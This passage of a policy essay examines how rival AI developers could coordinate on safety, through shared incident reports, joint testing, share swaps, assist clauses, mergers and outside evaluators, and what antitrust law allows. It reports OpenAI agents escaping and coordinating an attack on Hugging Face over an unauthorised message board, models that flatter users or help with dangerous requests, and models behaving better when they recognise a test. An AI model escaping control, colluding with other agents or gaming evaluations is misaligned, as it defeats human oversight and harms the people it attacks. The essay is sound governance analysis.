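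The groups are also a biased sample. As the unilateralist's curse implies, their founders were optimistic about the idea, and people who judged it harmful left no company to study. The companies that stay at the frontier are also those that were good at raising money and shipping products. Anthropic's success therefore doesn't show that careful developers usually stay competitive, since a more careful one might have failed early and attracted little notice.

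Most of the evidence comes from people with something to gain. OpenAI chose which of Musk's emails to publish, and Musk runs a rival. Anthropic employees assess Anthropic's influence while holding its shares. Independent critics have less money at stake, but they can't see the companies' internal discussions, and those who have warned for years that a company would do harm may be slow to notice any good it does. Some testimony is still useful. Karnofsky's admission that safety-minded staff speed up capabilities, for example, carries extra weight because it counts against his own side.

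The Musk trial made public years of private emails about why people founded OpenAI. Similar records from inside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could provide better evidence by showing whether managers shortened a round of tests because of a rival's launch, or adopted a safeguard because a rival had it. Plans dated before the rival acted would be the most useful, since people tend to remember their reasons as better than they were.

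Interruptions to a developer's business could also provide evidence. When export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026, its competitors briefly faced less competition. If Karnofsky is right about them, they should have carried on as before or tried to win over Anthropic's customers. If competition from Anthropic had been making them careless, they might have tested their next models for a little longer. A researcher with the companies' release schedules could look for signs of longer testing, though a few weeks is too short to settle much.

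A developer's choices when safety costs it money are better evidence than its statements. If Anthropic kept an expensive safeguard after a less careful rival had overtaken it, that would count in its favour, and it would count for more if the rival then adopted the safeguard. If Anthropic repeatedly weakened its rules when they were about to cost it money, that would count against it. OpenAI passed a smaller test of this kind when it withdrew a model.

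The companies could also make predictions that others can check. Anthropic might name a safety measure, state its cost, and forecast how many rivals will adopt it within a year, along with how many would do so if Anthropic had never introduced it. Nobody could check the second number directly, but if the first kept turning out far too high, the company would have reason to stop citing its influence to justify staying in the race.

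## How could rival research groups organise joint safety work?

Rivals have copied one another's less burdensome safety measures, but no company is known to have copied one that slowed it down much. A company might accept such a measure more readily if its competitors did too, but somebody has to organise that. The possible arrangements range from exchanging reports to merging into a single laboratory. Looser arrangements are easy to agree on but leave each company as keen to win as before. Companies can reduce the reward for winning through tighter arrangements, but only by giving up money or control.

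### Shared findings and standards

At a minimum, rival groups can tell one another what has gone wrong. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists incident reports, near-misses, alignment methods and technical standards among the things laboratories could share. The drawbacks are mostly staff time and embarrassment, plus the risk that a competitor learns something useful.

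Sharing a warning about a fault prevents more incidents when the fault is likely to affect every company. If each of five companies has an independent 20% chance of running into a particular fault this year, the expected number of incidents is one. If the first company to find it warns the others in time, the expected number falls to 0.67. But if the fault is inherent in the technology and all five would run into it without a warning, the warning cuts the number from five to one.

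The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 looks like that second kind of fault. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped, and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, exchanging more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. METR published an investigation, so OpenAI's competitors could study what had happened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

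The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's main body for this kind of exchange. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement for members to share information. Felstead found very few public details of how the agreement works, so outsiders can't tell whether members pass on serious warnings or only routine ones. Felstead's list of members does not include Musk's xAI.

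Governments have encouraged more of this. The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement establishes no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The US government has also taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

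Felstead suggests that companies could go a little further and pool computing power for safety work, or jointly build a model purely for trying out safety tests. Pooling can pay for research that no company would fund alone. If a project costs $9 million and is worth $4 million to each of three companies, none of them will pay for it alone, but all three gain if they split the cost equally.

Shared findings from joint safety work can make every competitor's AI safer, which may be a large benefit. But joint work doesn't change what a company gains by finishing first, so the companies race as hard as before.

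There is also little evidence on how well voluntary measures work. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and note that most risk management remains voluntary. A framework describes what a company plans to do, so the count doesn't show whether the companies carried out their plans. If companies agree on a common test that models can recognise, they may also all make the same mistake.

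### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. A rival's tests may catch problems that a company's own tests miss.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as its own models or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. Every model tested except o3 showed some sycophancy. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 at resisting some other attempts to get around their safeguards. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often and made more mistakes.

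Both companies therefore published unflattering results about themselves. But Felstead notes that they tested only models they had already released, so any fault they found had already reached the public.

Rival companies could test each other's unreleased models, but each would then learn how far the other had got. In some theoretical models of a race, competitors who learn that they are close together cut back on safety to stay ahead. An outside tester could reduce this danger by telling each company about the faults in the other's model while keeping the capability scores private.

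The trust involved in joint testing is fragile. Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Joint testing did not prevent this dispute, but Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, so such work can evidently continue despite a commercial conflict.

### Shares in a rival

The economist Robin Hanson suggested on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that rival AI projects could buy shares in each other. He took the idea from *Imperial*, a board game in which the players are bankers who finance the great powers. A banker whose country is threatened can fight or buy control of the country making the threat.

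For example, two companies might be racing for a prize worth $100 billion, with nothing for the loser. If each company's owners swap 25% of it for 25% of the other, they receive $75 billion when their own company wins and $25 billion when it loses. This reduces the gain from winning from $100 billion to $50 billion.

The effect on safety can be large in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which measures enmity, *e*, by how much a team minds losing to a rival that builds a safe AI. If each side holds a share *x* of the other and cares only about money, then

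*e* = (1 − 2*x*)/(1 − *x*).

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and nobody's capability known, the formula from that model gives these results.

| Share of the rival that each side holds | Gain from winning | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 billion | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | $80 billion | 0.89 | 44% |
| 25% | $50 billion | 0.67 | 25% |
| 33.3% | $33 billion | 0.5 | 0% |

Small stakes in rivals do little to reduce the risk, but a third is enough to eliminate it. This gets harder as the number of companies grows. With five, each would have to own about 19% of every rival and keep only 24% of itself to bring the risk to zero, which is almost a merger.

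Developers may also race for reasons other than money. Founders may want to be the ones who build AGI, or may fear what a rival would do with it, and dividends address neither motive. Hanson separated how a winning project treats the losers from whether its AI obeys anyone. Buying shares helps with the first problem. He blamed loss of control over the AI on poor judgement, especially among the most overconfident project leaders, and thought prediction markets might do more to persuade them of the danger.

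No leading developers have swapped large stakes in this way. The nearest example is Google's one-sided stake in Anthropic, which was about 14% by early 2025 and carried no voting rights. Google would benefit somewhat if Anthropic won, but the stake gives Anthropic's other owners no reason to welcome a win by Google. There is no public sign that it has made either company slow down.

### A promise to stop and assist

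OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI suggested that the promise would typically apply once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

A runner-up's promise to drop out could be very valuable if the leader believed it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race where all teams know each other's positions, the leader can choose only as much safety as its lead allows. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up and 0.6 ahead of the third team chooses 20% safety. If the runner-up is certain to drop out, the leader can choose 60%. Companies rarely make such promises because the runner-up gives up its chance of winning.

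OpenAI has never publicly acted on the clause in its Charter, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold the company to it. Felstead observes that the Charter doesn't define a value-aligned project or say how close counts as "close". He writes that this lack of criteria is a more basic problem than OpenAI changing the terms later, which critics might worry about.

The trigger for OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival also fails in a close race, where it matters most. Two companies might each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and each could reasonably call itself the leader. But the promise applies only to a project that gets close before OpenAI does. The people deciding whether a rival is careful enough to deserve help would also stand to lose their company's independence.

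A more usable clause would name an outside panel to judge who was ahead and which projects were safe enough, and would set the tests in advance. It would also settle what happens to the staff, computers and investors of the company that stops. Investors who had put in billions of dollars would want compensation, and a share swap made beforehand could provide some of it.

OpenAI seems to have moved away from its Charter's promise to step aside for another project. It published new principles in April 2026, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that they no longer mention stepping aside. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could mean a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI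 to letting another project win. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the older promise still holds.

### One project instead of several

Rivals would cooperate most closely if they stopped competing and built advanced AI together. People who propose this often point to CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. A "CERN for AI" could also be only a publicly funded laboratory for safety research, open to many countries. LawZero's funding from Canada and Germany is a small step in that direction. A cautious public project that also competes can make other developers more careful in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but they continue to develop AI separately.

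In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more drastic form of cooperation, which no government has tried. A Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban such work everywhere else.

The race models give a reason to want fewer competitors. In the earlier example where firms divide 100 units of resources, the winner's AI is safe 29% of the time with five firms and 80% of the time with two, and a single firm would have no rival to race against.

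Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues tentatively against merging the Western projects. The research group expects a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, but doubts that the effect would be large. Regulation could also restrain separate companies, and teams inside one giant project might still compete. A merger would also remove some benefits of rivalry, since companies look for faults in their competitors' systems and publish safety research partly to look more responsible than the others.

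If the West combined its computing power, it might gain a longer lead over China and have more time to pause near the end. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the technology, or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it harder to stop and wait. Forethought is also unsure whether a merger would improve security, because a single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with, but would be a more tempting target.

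Forethought mainly objects that the project would have too much power. Nobody outside it would have comparable AI, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice if somebody had given its systems a secret loyalty. It would also work more closely with the US government than several companies would. Companies in a competitive market have to sell access to stay in business. The project's founders could require it to sell access widely and submit to checks, but later leaders could reverse those policies.

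Merging rival projects could reduce the risk of a catastrophic accident but increase the risk that a small group seizes lasting power. In an invented example, separate projects have a 30% chance of an accident and, if there is none, a 5% chance of a seizure of power, so the chance of either disaster is 33.5%. A merger that cut the accident risk to 22% would be worth doing only if the chance of a seizure of power, again assuming no accident, stayed below about 15%. If the merger did not reduce the accident risk, any increase in the risk of a seizure of power would count against it.

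Forethought thinks the merger would do little to prevent accidents, since the race with China would probably intensify. This is the weakest part of its argument because, judging by the race models, competition between companies matters quite a lot. Its more modest claim, that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good, seems right. A consortium that included China would avoid the objection about racing, but it would concentrate power even more and be far harder to create.

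### Which agreements are legal?

American companies that want to cooperate have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Felstead's analysis suggests the following treatment.

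| What the rivals agree to do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models, exchange incident reports or build a model for testing | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
| Exchange future prices or release dates along with safety data | Risky, because it could help them collude |
| Set a minimum price for safer models, to pay for safety research | Illegal per se |
| Divide customers, with one serving businesses and the other consumers | Illegal per se |
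| Pause development together | Possibly illegal per se, as a limit on output |

A joint pause carries more legal risk than any other kind of safety cooperation, and its legality depends on how companies arrange it. Felstead examines four versions that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In all of them, if one company's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, that company pauses, the others pause similar work, and everyone resumes once safeguards are in place.

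If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure alone, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract between the companies to pause carries considerable risk. Each company could instead separately promise a shared auditor that it will pause if the auditor reports that any company's model has failed. Courts might still see this as a joint limit on output, but the auditor's independence would give the companies a better defence. If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

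In the pacing models, a conditional promise to slow down if the others do is often the only kind that holds, but it also looks the most like an agreement to restrict output. OpenAI's assist clause raises the same problem. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but it would need the other project's consent to assist it, and Felstead thinks a court might then treat the whole arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

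Existing antitrust protections don't cover a pause. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and lets the ventures limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. It would probably cover shared tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product. Felstead suggests adding a narrow exception for safety pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to specific dangers. He also favours a draft bill, modelled on a 2015 cybersecurity law, that would let companies exchange information about frontier risks.

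Regulators could help without a new law. Companies can already ask the Department of Justice how it would view a planned project. The department and the Federal Trade Commission also used to publish guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but they withdrew them in December 2024. Felstead wants new guidelines that cover AI safety, though the next administration could change them and private plaintiffs could still sue companies that follow them.

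### The waiver and the lawsuit

In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver. The waiver would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that the three companies had already been talking for weeks and were working on an industry standards body. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies didn't need a waiver to cooperate on safety.

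Amodei and Lehane could both be right, because they were talking about different things. Companies can probably test models and write standards together under existing law. An agreement to limit the pace of development is less clearly legal. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause even if the companies could verify it. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks the argument about the waiver has obscured how much safety work companies can already do together.

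Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether the requested antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, PYMNTS reported in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed another structure for safety talks. These suspicions are reasonable even if Amodei is sincere, because a joint limit on the pace of development protects whoever is ahead when it begins, and companies that meet to discuss safety can easily go on to discuss prices.

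On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the complaint relied on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait.

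Public statements may not be enough to prove an agreement, because courts have held that companies can watch one another and behave alike without having made one. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit can discourage cooperation. A company's lawyers may tell its executives to stop discussing safety with competitors or to stop praising competitors' proposals in public. Without that public praise, companies would find it harder to show that they are willing to slow down.

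In November, most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would suit testing and incident reports, which are probably lawful already and are held back mainly by legal uncertainty. It wouldn't be enough for a joint limit on the speed of AI development, because it wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Congress would have to pass an exemption or set the limit itself. A limit set by law seems better, since it would also bind companies that didn't want to join and reduce companies' need to negotiate with one another in private.

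Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that an American waiver would still leave the companies subject to Europe's competition law, and that there is nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent waiver.

### What the partners need to check

Each kind of cooperation fails if somebody can cheat without the others noticing, but they have to watch for something different in each case.

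| Form of cooperation | What the partners need to be able to check |
|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | That companies report their worst incidents as well as the harmless ones |
| Joint testing | That the tested model is the one in use, and that it doesn't behave better because it recognises the test |
| Shares in a rival | That owners haven't quietly sold their stake or bet against it |
| Promise to assist | Which project is ahead, and whether the other has really stopped |
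| Joint speed limit | How much computing power goes into new models, and how far AI is designing its successors |
| Single project | That no member is running a private project on the side |

Shareholdings are the easiest to check, because companies and regulators already record who owns what. Speed limits are probably the hardest. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares them with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Later treaties limited missiles that satellites could count, but a data centre training a more powerful AI looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions.

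Amodei presents evaluators working inside AI developers as the step that makes any promise about pacing verifiable. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in large banks.

### What small outside groups can contribute

Outside groups can do this checking without building an advanced AI of their own. By October 2026, six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can black out narrowly defined passages. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

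Other groups have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, was reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needed permission to publish its conclusions. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. This is a real difficulty, since the details that make a model valuable can also show how dangerous it is.

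"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He compared them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and thought they would spend most of their time keeping up with paperwork. He is right that they will miss things, but a small team can still detect violations that a company repeats. If it examines a random 5% of the company's projects, it has only a 5% chance of finding a violation that occurs once, but a 79% chance of finding at least one case when the company breaks the same rule in 30 projects. This works only if the evaluators choose what they examine.

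Evaluators also have to be independent of the company they evaluate. Anthropic pays Accenture for similar work, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. On the day the companies announced it, more than 100 researchers said in a public letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers and that no payment should depend on their findings. METR takes no money from AI companies, though critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool, which would also stop a company from replacing a strict evaluator with a lenient one.

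Sharing tools may be the cheapest way to contribute. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gives away software called Inspect for running tests on AI models, and a small group can write a test for it that every company can use. The signatories of the White House accord still have to work out how to test their models, so a good free test could become the standard. The group that wrote it would have to keep some of the questions secret and replace them often. An outside group could also collect incident reports from all the companies, remove the names and trade secrets, and publish the lessons. Airlines have had a similar system since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports of near-accidents because pilots were reluctant to send them to the agency that could take away their licences.
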